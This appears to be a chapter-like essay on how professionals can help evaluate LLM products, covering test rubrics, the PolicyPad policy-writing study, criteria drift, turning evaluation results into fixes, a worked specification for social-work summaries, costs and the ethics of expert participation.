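Fieldwork can also correct a test that a team has already written. Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* describes a hypothetical AI agent that flags problems with sales orders. In the team's first test scenarios, each problem affects only one order. User research then shows that staff usually handle several linked orders, so a change to one affects the others. An agent could pass all the single-order tests without facing the trade-offs that make the job difficult, so the team adds linked orders to the test.

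Writing test cases takes a lot of expert time. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the medical benchmark HealthBench. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) suggests planning each review session to produce several test cases and reference answers, which the team can reuse for years.

The test also needs checking. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, classes a rubric as too easy if an answer that makes the predicted mistakes would still meet all the mandatory criteria. A team could check its rubric for medical letters by writing a good letter, deleting the repeat prescription and grading the result. If the letter still passes, including the prescription should be a mandatory criterion.

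### Rules that experts could not test

Developers of general-purpose chatbots also write requirements, in the form of large language model (LLM) policies. These rules and guidelines, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, shape how a model behaves. Developers can use a policy to guide the people who rate a model's answers and to train the model directly.

*PolicyPad* gives an unusually detailed account of professionals writing such rules. Over 15 weeks, from January to April 2024, OpenAI and outside researchers ran the 19 workshops with nine mental health experts to decide how a model should respond to people who ask about their mental health. The experts, eight of whom had doctorates, met for 60 to 90 minutes at a time. In the earlier weeks, they mostly sorted example requests into categories. Later, they drafted rules in a shared spreadsheet, merged similar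 ones and voted on them.

Example conversations helped the experts think of rules. After reading some, one expert wanted the model to ask how severe a person's dark thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. Another suggested asking people to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten. A third wanted the model to find out what therapy someone could afford before recommending a service.

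The experts did not have a model that followed their draft rules. One said that a clinician can sometimes help by playing down a client's feelings, but that a model would struggle to tell when this was appropriate. The group therefore wrote a rule against playing down feelings, but never found out whether it worked or had side effects. Another expert warned that a rule that seemed good "may have an unanticipated consequence". The experts could try ideas on public chatbots during the workshops, but the researchers did not see anyone do so. The experts also spent a lot of time on the exact wording of category labels, which the facilitators thought a language model could refine later.

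### A tool for testing rules while writing them

The researchers then built a tool called PolicyPad and showed the experts early versions in the last three workshops. A group writes its policy in a shared document. Each person also has a private panel beside it, where the model Llama 3.3 responds to example conversations according to the current draft. Users can change a rule and regenerate the response, or continue the conversation to look for weaknesses. A group can also rewrite a response together, and a second model then suggests a rule that would produce a similar response. An automated check compares the draft with a short list of principles, such as clear wording and consistency with professional practice.

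To evaluate PolicyPad, the researchers recruited 10 mental health experts and 12 legal experts and divided them into eight groups. Five of the mental health experts had attended the OpenAI workshops. Each group wrote one section of a policy with PolicyPad and another with a simpler tool, and had 25 minutes for each. One section covered the model's tone and the other strict limits for safety and legal compliance. The researchers varied the order of the tools and sections between groups.

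The simpler tool had the same editor and model but lacked the built-in conversations, suggested rules and list of principles. Experts could test their rules with either tool, so the comparison shows what the additional features contributed but not how much the OpenAI workshops lost by having no model to test.

The groups wrote 40 novel policy statements with PolicyPad (51.9% of all statements written with it) and 10 with the simpler tool (18.2%), which implies totals of 77 and 55 statements.

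To judge novelty, the researchers compared each statement with OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's 2023 constitution and principles from the earlier workshops by Cheong and colleagues. They first asked GPT-4.1 whether each statement was novel, using three prompts that defined novelty differently. If any of the three answers was no, they counted the statement as not novel. Two researchers then independently judged the remaining statements alongside relevant quotations from the existing documents, and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.41). They resolved most disagreements through discussion, and counted the two statements they could not agree on as not novel.

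Many of the novel statements described when a model should refer someone to a professional. One legal group proposed that the model should answer "what can I do" questions but refer "what should I do" questions to a lawyer. Other statements set out procedures, such as telling users early on that the conversation is not confidential, or giving crisis contacts with little surrounding text. Some required the model to ask for key facts first, such as where a person with a legal question lives.

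### Why a novel rule may not be a better one

Experts also rated a policy by another group in their profession on whether it addressed important considerations and whether they agreed with it. The median was 4 out of 5 for each tool on both questions, with no significant difference between the tools. A study with eight groups could easily miss a modest difference, but the ratings provide no evidence that the more novel policies were better.

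A rule can be new because other developers considered and rejected it. The documents used for comparison are also mostly general, so a detailed procedure from therapy or law is likely to count as novel whether or not it helps anyone. Some of the novelty may have come from the software, since the groups accepted every rule it suggested. One participant said the suggestions helped generate other ideas even when they were not quite right.

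Participants saw the model's responses improve as they edited the rules. But they judged responses to the same few conversations they had used to write the rules, and nobody tested the finished policies on new conversations or with real users. One legal group wanted the model to require users to state their jurisdiction before it gave a full answer. That rule could prevent wrong advice, or it could lead a frightened tenant to give up. A trial with users could show which happens more often.

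The rules may also work differently in a finished product. PolicyPad supplies them as instructions to an existing model, and a developer who trains another model on the same text may get different behaviour. *PolicyPad* describes its policies as rough prototypes and leaves making them ready for use to future research. That work would include settling disagreements. People in the sessions rarely challenged one another directly, but the mental health experts disagreed about whether a model should ever act like a therapist, and the legal experts disagreed about whether it should suggest next steps.

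### Criteria that change during grading

Even when experts can test a rule, they may change their minds about what it means. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) asked nine people who build products with language models to write automated checks for GPT-3.5's output on a simple task. The model had picked out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and described them. Participants graded some of the results as good or bad. The EvalGen tool suggested criteria and searched for checks that matched their grades.

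Participants changed their criteria as they graded outputs, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Some added a criterion when they saw a new type of bad output. Some also reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to accept those whose items were mostly proper nouns. One of them twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades.

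Participants also meant different things by the same rule. All of them wanted outputs without hashtags. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to ignore Nike altogether, and another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both a check that looked for the hash sign, which suited only the second participant.

A study of nine people using an old model can't show how common criteria drift is, but its cause probably remains, because part of people's standard is still tacit. More recently, the teaching experts in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* refined their criteria for a chatbot in sessions where they compared its answers with an automated grader's scores.

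People may revise criteria because they have noticed a harm they had not foreseen, but they may also be lowering the standard to fit the product, for example when they relax "all" to "most" after seeing what the model can do. To guard against this, a team can record the reason for each change and regrade earlier outputs under the new wording. It should also settle the criteria before grading a final set of outputs that nobody has seen. One participant thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria, which would at least make some of the changes happen earlier.

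### Scores that lead to no change

A team with stable criteria can still get results it can't use. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop or evaluate products built on language models. Seventeen had difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements, a problem the researchers call the results-actionability gap.

Sometimes a finding was too vague to specify a change. One team showed its chatbot to a young Black woman, who found it patronising. The developers had not noticed this and accepted that they needed to do something. But her comment could have justified changing the chatbot's tone, the length of its replies or the whole structure of the conversation.

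In other cases, the result was specific but its cause was unclear. A product may combine a language model with written instructions, a search system and many settings, any of which could be at fault. One participant said a score of 4.6 out of ten is very hard to improve if you don't know what caused it. Another said the problem may lie in a combination of six components, and that finding it can require a new set of tests.

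Some companies had not decided what they would do about a bad result. A participant who worked on case management software asked what would happen if the product scored 0.5 for groundedness, a measure of whether answers match the source documents. The best reply the participant got was "we'll monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether the company would withdraw the product over a bad score. Another participant described teams that learned of problems late in development and released the product anyway.

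van der Maden and colleagues recommend three practices, based partly on what had worked for some of the teams. One is to plan the evaluation along with the product. A participant did this by listing the outcomes to prevent, identifying the hazards that could lead to them and turning these into requirements. Every test then corresponded to a requirement, so a failed test showed which requirement the product did not meet. The researchers also suggest asking experts to explain why an output is bad, and changing one component at a time.

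The study did not test whether these practices work. Changing one component at a time could also miss a fault that arises only from a combination of components. Asking for explanations seems especially promising for research with professionals. If a doctor says a letter is poor because the patient won't know to contact the pharmacy, the developer has the start of a requirement, which a score of two out of five would not provide.

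Explanations can also show that a team is measuring the wrong thing. In another example from Microsoft Design, a team treated longer conversations with its AI system as a sign of success. Interviews and observation showed that people stayed longer because they were confused and kept rephrasing their questions. The team then measured completed tasks instead, and repeated questions fell by nearly a third within two development cycles. This is the company's own account, and it does not name the product.

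### Can fieldwork become a list of requirements?

Researchers had trouble turning observations into requirements long before language models existed. Around 1990, a team from Lancaster University studied air traffic controllers in London, who kept a paper strip for each flight in a rack and sorted the strips by hand. The team found that handling the strips made controllers pay attention to each flight and notice possible conflicts. Automating the sorting, which might seem an obvious step to an engineer, could therefore have removed a safety check that was not in any official procedure.

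*From ethnographic record to system design* (Hughes, Randall and Shapiro, 1992) identifies features of cooperative work that engineers are likely to overlook and discusses the limits on ethnographers' ability to mediate between users and designers. *Presenting ethnography in requirements engineering* (Hughes, O'Brien and colleagues) names time pressure and the length of the studies as practical obstacles. *Social analysis in the requirements engineering process* (Viller and Sommerville) responds with Coherence, a structured method for analysing the social side of work when writing requirements.

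In *Implications for Design*, Dourish (2006) objected to the expectation that ethnographic papers in human-computer interaction end with recommendations for designers. Reviewers often judged papers by these recommendations. Dourish argued that this reduces the ethnographer to a collector of facts and obscures the explanation that connects them. He also argued that people will always adapt technology to their circumstances, so designers should not treat adaptation as a defect that a better design would eliminate. In his view, the most useful result of a study may be advice about what not to build.

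Dourish objected to using design recommendations as the measure of a study's value. He did not oppose recommendations as such, and cited the Lancaster research as a case where fieldwork and design had worked well together.

The nurses in Thailand who discouraged patients from taking an AI eye test show why his objection still matters. A developer could respond by requiring the system to reject fewer than 5% of images. This would help, but the nurses were worried about the hardship a referral caused. If the system later referred more patients for some other reason, the nurses might discourage patients from taking the test again, even though the system still met the requirement.

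However, a developer can't run an explanation as a test each time the model changes. A reasonable compromise is to write a testable requirement, keep the explanation with it, and accept "do not use AI for this" as a possible conclusion.

### An illustrative specification

The following example starts from an error that a social worker described to the Ada Lovelace Institute, in which a draft record mentioned suicidal ideation that nobody had raised. The other details are hypothetical.

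A social worker visits a woman whose husband has recently died. The woman says she is exhausted and doesn't know how she will manage the house. In its summary, the AI tool writes that she "expressed suicidal ideation". The social worker deletes the sentence and reports the error, and the council keeps the recording, transcript, draft and the tool's version number.

**Failure mode.** The summary states a risk that nobody expressed in the conversation. This wording also covers invented abuse, neglect or violence.

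**Required behaviour.**

1. Every statement about risk must be traceable to a passage in the transcript that supports it, and must make clear who said it and whom it concerns.
2. The summary must distinguish present risks from past ones, and disclosures from denials.
3. The tool must not infer a risk from someone's mood, diagnosis or circumstances.
4. The summary must include every risk that someone expressed. If the meaning is unclear, it must quote the words and ask the social worker to decide.

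To check the first requirement, graders have to read the linked passage in the transcript, because the tool could link to one that doesn't support the statement. The transcript can also be wrong. If the woman says "I'm tired of living here" and the tool transcribes "I'm tired of living", the summary may match the transcript and still be false, so some tests should start from recordings of actors who follow a known script.

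**Test cases.** Each type below would need many different conversations.

| What happens in the conversation | What the summary must do |
|---|---|
| A grieving person describes exhaustion but no risk | Make no statement about suicide |
| The social worker asks about suicidal thoughts and the person says no | Record the question and the denial |
| A person talks about their brother's suicide attempt | Attribute the attempt to the brother |
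| A person describes an attempt ten years ago and says they are safe now | Record both, with the date |
| A person says their family would be better off without them | Quote the remark and flag it for the social worker |
| A person mentions suicidal thoughts briefly during a long talk about housing | Include the disclosure |

Every row except the first can reveal an omission, and the last two matter most because the person may be at risk now. If the council counted only false statements, a tool that never mentioned suicide would get a perfect score, even if it left someone in danger without help. The council should count false statements and omissions separately, so that a good result on one can't hide a bad result on the other.

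**Pass mark.** Suppose the council wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of summaries contain a false statement about risk. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases would be 0.99^n. The council needs enough cases to bring this chance down to 5%:

0.99^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The tool must therefore pass 299 cases without an error. If it makes one error, the council needs 473 cases in total to support the same claim. To show that the error rate is below 0.1%, the council needs about 3,000 cases without an error. Testing for omissions requires a separate set of about 300 conversations, each containing a risk that the summary should mention.

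These figures hold only if the graders notice every error. If they notice only half, the council needs about 600 clean cases instead of 300. The cases also have to be independent and resemble the council's real conversations, because 300 versions of one script would provide little evidence about other visits.

The test is strict enough that good tools will often fail it. A tool with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 cases without an error. Its supplier may want to repeat the test until the tool passes, but unlimited attempts would also let worse tools through. A tool with an error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of passing each time, and so a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The council should agree on the number of attempts in advance and use new cases for each one.

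To monitor the tool, someone compares a random sample of approved summaries with their recordings each month. The council also counts the risk statements that social workers delete from drafts, since these are near misses that never reach the official record. A monthly sample of 50 has only about a 40% chance of including an error that affects 1% of summaries, so finding no errors in a month doesn't prove that the tool is safe.

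The council decides in advance how it will respond to each result. If a false risk statement reaches an approved record, staff correct the record, tell everyone who received it and check similar cases. If a second one appears within three months, the council switches off the tool's risk summaries until the supplier has found the cause. Whenever the supplier changes the model, the council repeats the tests before staff use the new version.

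### Failures that a model rule cannot fix

To decide what kind of repair a failure needs, a team can ask whether the harm would still have happened if the model's output had been perfect. If so, a new rule for the model won't prevent it. Even if a perfect output would have prevented the harm, another repair may be cheaper or more reliable than a new rule. At the London practice where a distracted staff member saved the uncorrected summary, for example, the software could have replaced the original as soon as someone corrected it.

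The council in the example might find several problems that call for different repairs:

| Problem | Type of repair | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| The tool infers suicidal ideation from a person's grief | Model rule | The supplier adds the rule and tests the tool against it |
| Social workers can't quickly find the words behind a statement | Interface | The tool shows the passage beside the statement and plays the recording |
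| Staff skim drafts because they have too many cases | Staffing | Managers allow time for checking and reduce caseloads |
| The supplier updates the model without notice, or deletes recordings before anyone can check them | Procurement | The contract requires notice, a chance to retest and access to recordings for long enough to check the summaries |

A rule for the model may reduce the number of false statements, but social workers will have no more time to find those that remain. An interface change can also cause a new failure. If staff have to click to confirm every risk statement, some will start clicking without reading. The council should therefore watch people use the new version, as Penda Health did when it tried to fix its alerts.

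Even when a model rule is the right fix, someone has to decide how widely it should apply. A ban on inferring suicidal ideation makes sense for a tool that summarises social work visits. In a general-purpose model, the same ban could hinder a psychiatrist who wants help recognising indirect signs of risk. The tool's supplier should therefore put the rule in the tool's instructions, without waiting for the model's developer to change a policy that affects millions of other users.

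If the tool keeps failing the tests, the council can still use it to summarise the rest of the visit and have social workers write the risk section themselves.

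## Costs, and what professionals are asked to give

The council in the last example needs about 300 test conversations just to check for false statements about risk. Experienced social workers are the best people to write and judge these conversations, but they already have too many cases. All five methods need professionals' time, and some also require knowledge that took years to acquire.

### What the methods cost

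Studies seldom publish a full budget, so a comparison has to start from hours and rates of pay. To test the *PolicyPad* tool, for example, the researchers paid 22 experts $150 each for a 90-minute session:

22 × $150 = $3,300

The $3,300 payment covered 33 hours of expert time, but not recruitment, preparation or analysis. Introductions, demonstrations and interviews took up 40 minutes of each 90-minute session, which left about 18 hours in total for writing policies.

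Benchmarks can cost more than this to make. *ORCA* (2026), which tests how well models translate data science code, took its annotators and senior experts about 1,400 hours, or roughly $33,600 at $24 an hour. Expert grading can cost even more. At PolicyPad's rate of $100 an hour, the 1,980 comparisons that Patwardhan and colleagues needed to grade one model on GDPval would cost about $200,000. A program can grade some benchmarks for almost nothing, so their cost per model falls as more developers use them.

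More realistic tasks take more of professionals' time. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, experts estimated that the healthcare tasks would take 13.6 hours each on average, about twice the figure for GDPval's published tasks. If a hospital had its own staff do all 50 tasks once for comparison with a model, the work would take about 680 hours.

Low costs can mean hurried judgements. For *LexPilot* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, two law graduates earned $15 an hour. Each reviewed 800 draft consultations in 15 hours, or just over a minute per consultation. That may be enough time to notice a missing basic fact, but not to think through an unusual case.

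The table gives one example of each method. The projects differ in size and purpose, so it doesn't rank the methods by price.

| Example | Researchers' time | Professionals' time | Pay | Delay before publication | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: *ORCA* | Not reported | About 1,400 hours | $24 an hour | Not reported | Hired annotators; no workplace needed |
| Red teaming: the 2024 healthcare workshop | Not reported | About 2 hours each from 46 people, 18 of them with a clinical background | Not reported | Published the following year | People at a conference |
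| Action research (part of a cycle): *Configuration Work* | 30 hours of meetings and 8 of interviews; analysis not reported | The same sessions, plus exercises of unreported length | Paid; amount not reported | 8 to 9 months | Applicants, outside their workplaces |
| Ethnographic embedding: *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* | 70.8 hours of observation over 12 weeks; analysis not reported | 9 hours in workshops; other time not reported | Hourly; rate not reported | About 7 months | The researcher joined the team |
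| Co-design workshop: *PolicyPad* test sessions | 12 hours to run eight sessions; other time not reported | 33 hours | $3,300 | Not reported | Personal contacts and mailing lists |

Publication delays matter more to outsiders than to the people involved, who can act on a finding the day they hear it. The OpenAI workshops that led to PolicyPad ended in April 2024, but the preprint did not appear until September 2025.

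Access to professionals is hard to measure in hours or dollars. *Eliciting Domain Expertise in the Absence of Formal Authority*, by Narayanan, Vendraminelli and Karunakaran, is based on four years of fieldwork at a large fashion company, where AI developers needed to learn from stock allocators, store managers and finance managers but had no authority to make them attend a meeting. The researchers compared two projects by the same developers, who obtained the expertise they needed in only one of them. The developers did better when it was clear who was responsible for the task, when it was central to those people's jobs, and when everyone did it in much the same way. Two projects are too few to show which of these conditions mattered most.

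Researchers seem to choose methods that need less access. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of how companies try to develop AI responsibly. Of these, 106 used interviews, 26 used workshops, and only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers watch people work and ask questions as they go. These studies mostly concern people who build AI, but if research on AI users follows the same pattern, it will miss many of the habits and workarounds that people don't mention in interviews.

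### Twelve weeks with a chatbot team

In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) show what developers can ask of experts. From June to August 2025, one of the researchers worked alongside three developers at a private US university who were building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The developers needed help from the consultants who already gave this advice. The researcher attended daily meetings, read the team's messages and observed for 70.8 hours, about six hours a week.

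The developers first wanted to record real consultations to train the model and judge its answers. They dropped this plan because recording might have put off lecturers who came for confidential help. They then staged some conversations, but could recruit only four people to play the lecturers, and the transcripts needed a lot of editing. Finally, they built a simulator in which a language model played a lecturer asking for advice. Eighteen experts, paid by the hour, typed replies when it suited them and produced more than 130 conversations.

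This was still too little to train on, so the team generated 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on those of the experts. It had no time to check them before training. Each workaround solved a practical problem but made the training data less like real consultations, and an error in the synthetic conversations could have reached the chatbot without any expert seeing it. Someone who tested only the finished chatbot might find the error but would struggle to trace its source.

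The simulator also tired the experts. One expert could manage only two or three conversations at a time before the problems began to repeat, and looked for more interesting ones to stay engaged. If others did the same, the data would contain too few routine problems, which may be the ones lecturers bring most often.

Writing evaluation criteria was difficult for a different reason. In each of three 90-minute workshops, the team asked two experts to improve the criteria that a second language model would use to grade the chatbot. Some experts found themselves judging the chatbot instead of the criteria. One wanted to see the criteria in advance to have time to connect them with their own work. The experts couldn't immediately see how changing a criterion affected the scores, and they made mostly minor edits.

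The team later asked experts to grade whole conversations, but this proved too tedious, so the developers took over the grading. The developers had sought the experts' help because they knew too little about teaching to set the standard themselves. They had since learned something from the experts, but nobody knows how closely their grades matched those the experts would have given.

Some experts worried about where their knowledge would go. One said of the simulator, "I'm giving it all my tips and tricks". Experts were willing to contribute partly because their own university ran the project, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a company. A commercial developer might therefore get less candid help for the same pay. The study covered one team and ended before the chatbot's release, so it can't show whether any of these problems led to bad advice.

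### Findings that outlast a model

Long studies risk describing systems that people no longer use. By the time Iftikhar and colleagues published their 18-month study, developers had released stronger models than the counsellors had tested. Comparisons with written rules also become outdated. Anthropic, for example, has since rewritten the constitution that *PolicyPad* used to judge novelty.

Whenever a model changes, researchers need to retest findings about what it writes, such as how often it invents a symptom, which requests it refuses, and whether it describes men and women differently. Findings about responsibility usually last longer. If a hospital holds a nurse responsible for summaries she has no time to check, switching to a better model does not change that rule.

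Checking and workload depend on both the model and the workplace. A more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct, but staff who rarely find an error may stop looking. Someone will probably still need to check the output several models from now, but the time this takes may change. METR's first estimate of AI's effect on programmers' speed, for example, soon went out of date.

There is some evidence that gaps in developers' understanding of work can persist for decades. In 1993, the anthropologist Diana Forsythe reported that the builders of expert systems, an earlier form of AI, left social and maintenance tasks out of their idea of work. *AI Failure Loops in Devalued Work* (Kawakami, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found similar omissions in later machine-learning systems.

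Stored cases make retesting much cheaper. Iftikhar and colleagues published their 27 simulated therapy sessions with the psychologists' assessments. A developer can give the same client messages to a new model within minutes, then pay experts only to judge the replies. If an expert takes five minutes per reply, judging 100 replies would take just over eight hours, while repeating the original study would take another 18 months.

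A stored case can only show whether a known failure has gone away. Public cases may also end up in training data, so a model could do well on them without improving more generally. A team should therefore keep some cases private and add new ones from current work. It also needs to return to the workplace when people's use of AI changes, for example when staff who used to ask a chatbot questions start leaving an agent to work alone.

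### Participation without influence

Professionals may give their time and still have no effect on the system. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn against "participation-washing", in which an organisation presents exploitative or token involvement as genuine participation. They distinguish three forms of participation:

- **Work.** People supply data or labour that improves a system, often without consent, credit or pay. Someone who identifies traffic lights in an online security test may be labelling images for a company.
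- **Consultation.** Designers ask people for their views in short, separate projects, and may then ignore them.
- **Justice.** Designers and the people affected form long-term partnerships for mutual benefit and share control of the process.

*Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) links these forms to Sherry Arnstein's "ladder of citizen participation", which ranks public processes by how much power they give citizens. In *Power to the People?* (2022), Birhane, Isaac and colleagues accept that participation can empower people but warn that organisations can co-opt it. They argue that organisers need to consider who should benefit most.

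By these standards, the OpenAI workshops look closest to consultation. The experts wrote the rules, but OpenAI's researchers or their collaborators set the agenda for each session. The experts all called the collaboration enjoyable and productive, but people can enjoy a workshop and learn from it without having much power over the product. A better test of influence is whether anyone can name a decision that the participants changed.

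Sloane and colleagues also see a conflict between participation and growth. A company may design a tool with one hospital's staff and then sell it to 50 others, where the work is different and nobody was consulted. Consulting people in every new setting would reduce the savings that make software profitable. Sloane and colleagues therefore want companies to budget for continuing participation, and they doubt that corporate products can ever meet the standard of justice.

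Consultation can find failures even if participants have no power. The lawyers who warned that chatbot conversations lack legal protection were right, whether or not any developer listened. But this doesn't answer the charge of unfairness, and being ignored may discourage people from reporting later failures.

### Work whose skill goes unrecognised

Kawakami and colleagues argue that some professionals have especially little influence because other people undervalue their skill. They reviewed research on AI in US social work, home healthcare and school teaching. Most workers in these fields are women. The jobs tend to have low status, and social work and teaching also tend to pay less than other jobs requiring similar education.

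Researchers have described an "AI failure loop" in which managers and developers underestimate the skill in a job and overestimate what AI can do. They exclude workers from the design, put managers' needs first and choose evaluations that favour the AI system. The workers then have to use the tool and take the blame when it fails, which makes their skill look even less important.

Their clearest example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers decide how to respond to reports of child maltreatment. It gives each family a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. The social workers' training and legal duties required them to judge immediate danger instead. The tool's creators asked for the workers' views only after building the model, in narrow surveys about whether they had understood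 a short training session. One worker said that when staff questioned a score, they were usually told why it was right.

Home health aides, who help older and disabled people with daily life, have received less attention from designers. A 2022 review found only nine studies of technology to support them. In seven, aides were one of several user groups, and none of the nine evaluated the long-term effect on aides. In schools, some AI tutoring systems let each pupil work at their own pace, but teachers had to keep the class roughly together. When schools made little use of the technology, teachers often got the blame.

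Early AI tools for doctors also failed, so poor design is not confined to low-status jobs. Kawakami and colleagues accept this but point out that doctors could ignore a bad tool, which gave developers a reason to ask what was wrong. The social workers could not ignore theirs, because their agency expected them not to disagree with the tool's score too often.

This explanation is plausible, but the review can't show how much of the failure was due to low status. The researchers chose three occupations they had already studied, and most of their examples predate generative AI. A stronger test would compare the same tool in workplaces where staff can refuse it and workplaces where they can't.

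### How fear distorts the evidence

A workplace where disagreement is risky will produce misleading records. Some social workers in Allegheny feared they would lose their jobs if they disagreed with the score too often, so they limited their disagreements. An agency that measured staff's trust in the score by counting how often they followed it would overestimate that trust.

Employers who discourage AI can create the opposite error, because staff hide their use of it. *Configuration Work* notes that people may see relying on a chatbot as lazy, unethical or a sign of incompetence. Several participants said people at work kept quiet about their use, especially the uses they considered most problematic.

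Suppose 50 people at a firm use a chatbot and ten of them have made a serious mistake with it, a rate of 20%. If only 20 admit to using it, and one of them reports a mistake, a survey will show a rate of 5%. A larger survey would not correct this if people still hid their use and their mistakes.

Fear of replacement can also affect what experts tell developers. Narayanan and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts may withhold or obscure their knowledge if they think a developer wants to codify it. Others may exaggerate a tool's failures to protect their jobs. Experts also leave things out for reasons unrelated to fear, as when home health aides and teachers tend to talk about what clients or pupils need unless designers ask about the workers' own needs.

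Researchers can reduce these distortions by keeping managers out of recruitment and interviews. The Sciences Po studio met away from workplaces and gave participants paid chatbot accounts for greater privacy. Kawakami and colleagues suggest working with unions and worker advocates, since managers who arrange access may influence the research. Chat logs can also help by preserving details that people forget, but participants still choose which conversations to donate.

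### What professionals could receive in return

The simplest response to the ethical objections is to pay participants. Sloane and colleagues want companies to pay people whose labour improves their systems, and Kawakami and colleagues recommend buying workers' time directly. Payment matters especially for home health aides, many of whom can't afford to give up an afternoon's wages. But an hourly fee doesn't reflect the value of knowledge that a company may use for years. Szymanski and colleagues therefore suggest that experts could also receive acknowledgement, authorship or shared rights in what a system produces.

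Experts also need to know what they are agreeing to before they start, because it is hard to remove one person's contribution after a team has turned 130 conversations into 1,000 synthetic ones and trained a model on them. Szymanski and colleagues propose that consent forms state whether contributions will be used for training, evaluation or a released product. An agreement similar to a licence could limit that use to research or to one organisation. Consent means little if staff feel unable to refuse a manager who asks for volunteers.

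Limits on training data can't fully resolve the worry that professionals are helping to automate their own work. A counsellor who explains why a chatbot's reply is harmful also helps its developer build a better substitute for counsellors. Refusing might protect counsellors' work, but it could leave clients with a more dangerous chatbot. Professionals can reasonably disagree about which matters more, so researchers should tell them plainly that a finding may speed up automation.

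A right to publish makes it harder for a company to suppress an unwelcome result. In the OpenAI workshops, the company and the outside researchers shared the data, but the researchers did their own analysis and published it separately. An employer may need to remove confidential details from a paper, but it doesn't need a veto over the conclusions. Workers also have an interest in controlling data about themselves, because managers could monitor staff using records that were collected to improve a tool.

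The most demanding reply is to give professionals a say in whether their employer adopts a tool and when it stops using it. Employers could fairly object to an unlimited veto, because staff who fear for their jobs could block a tool that helps patients. Staff and managers could instead agree in advance on what evidence would suspend the tool. Without such an agreement, critics may have to rely on public pressure. Kawakami and colleagues report that critical research contributed to some US states' decisions to stop using child welfare algorithms similar to Allegheny's, but by then social workers had already had to work with them.
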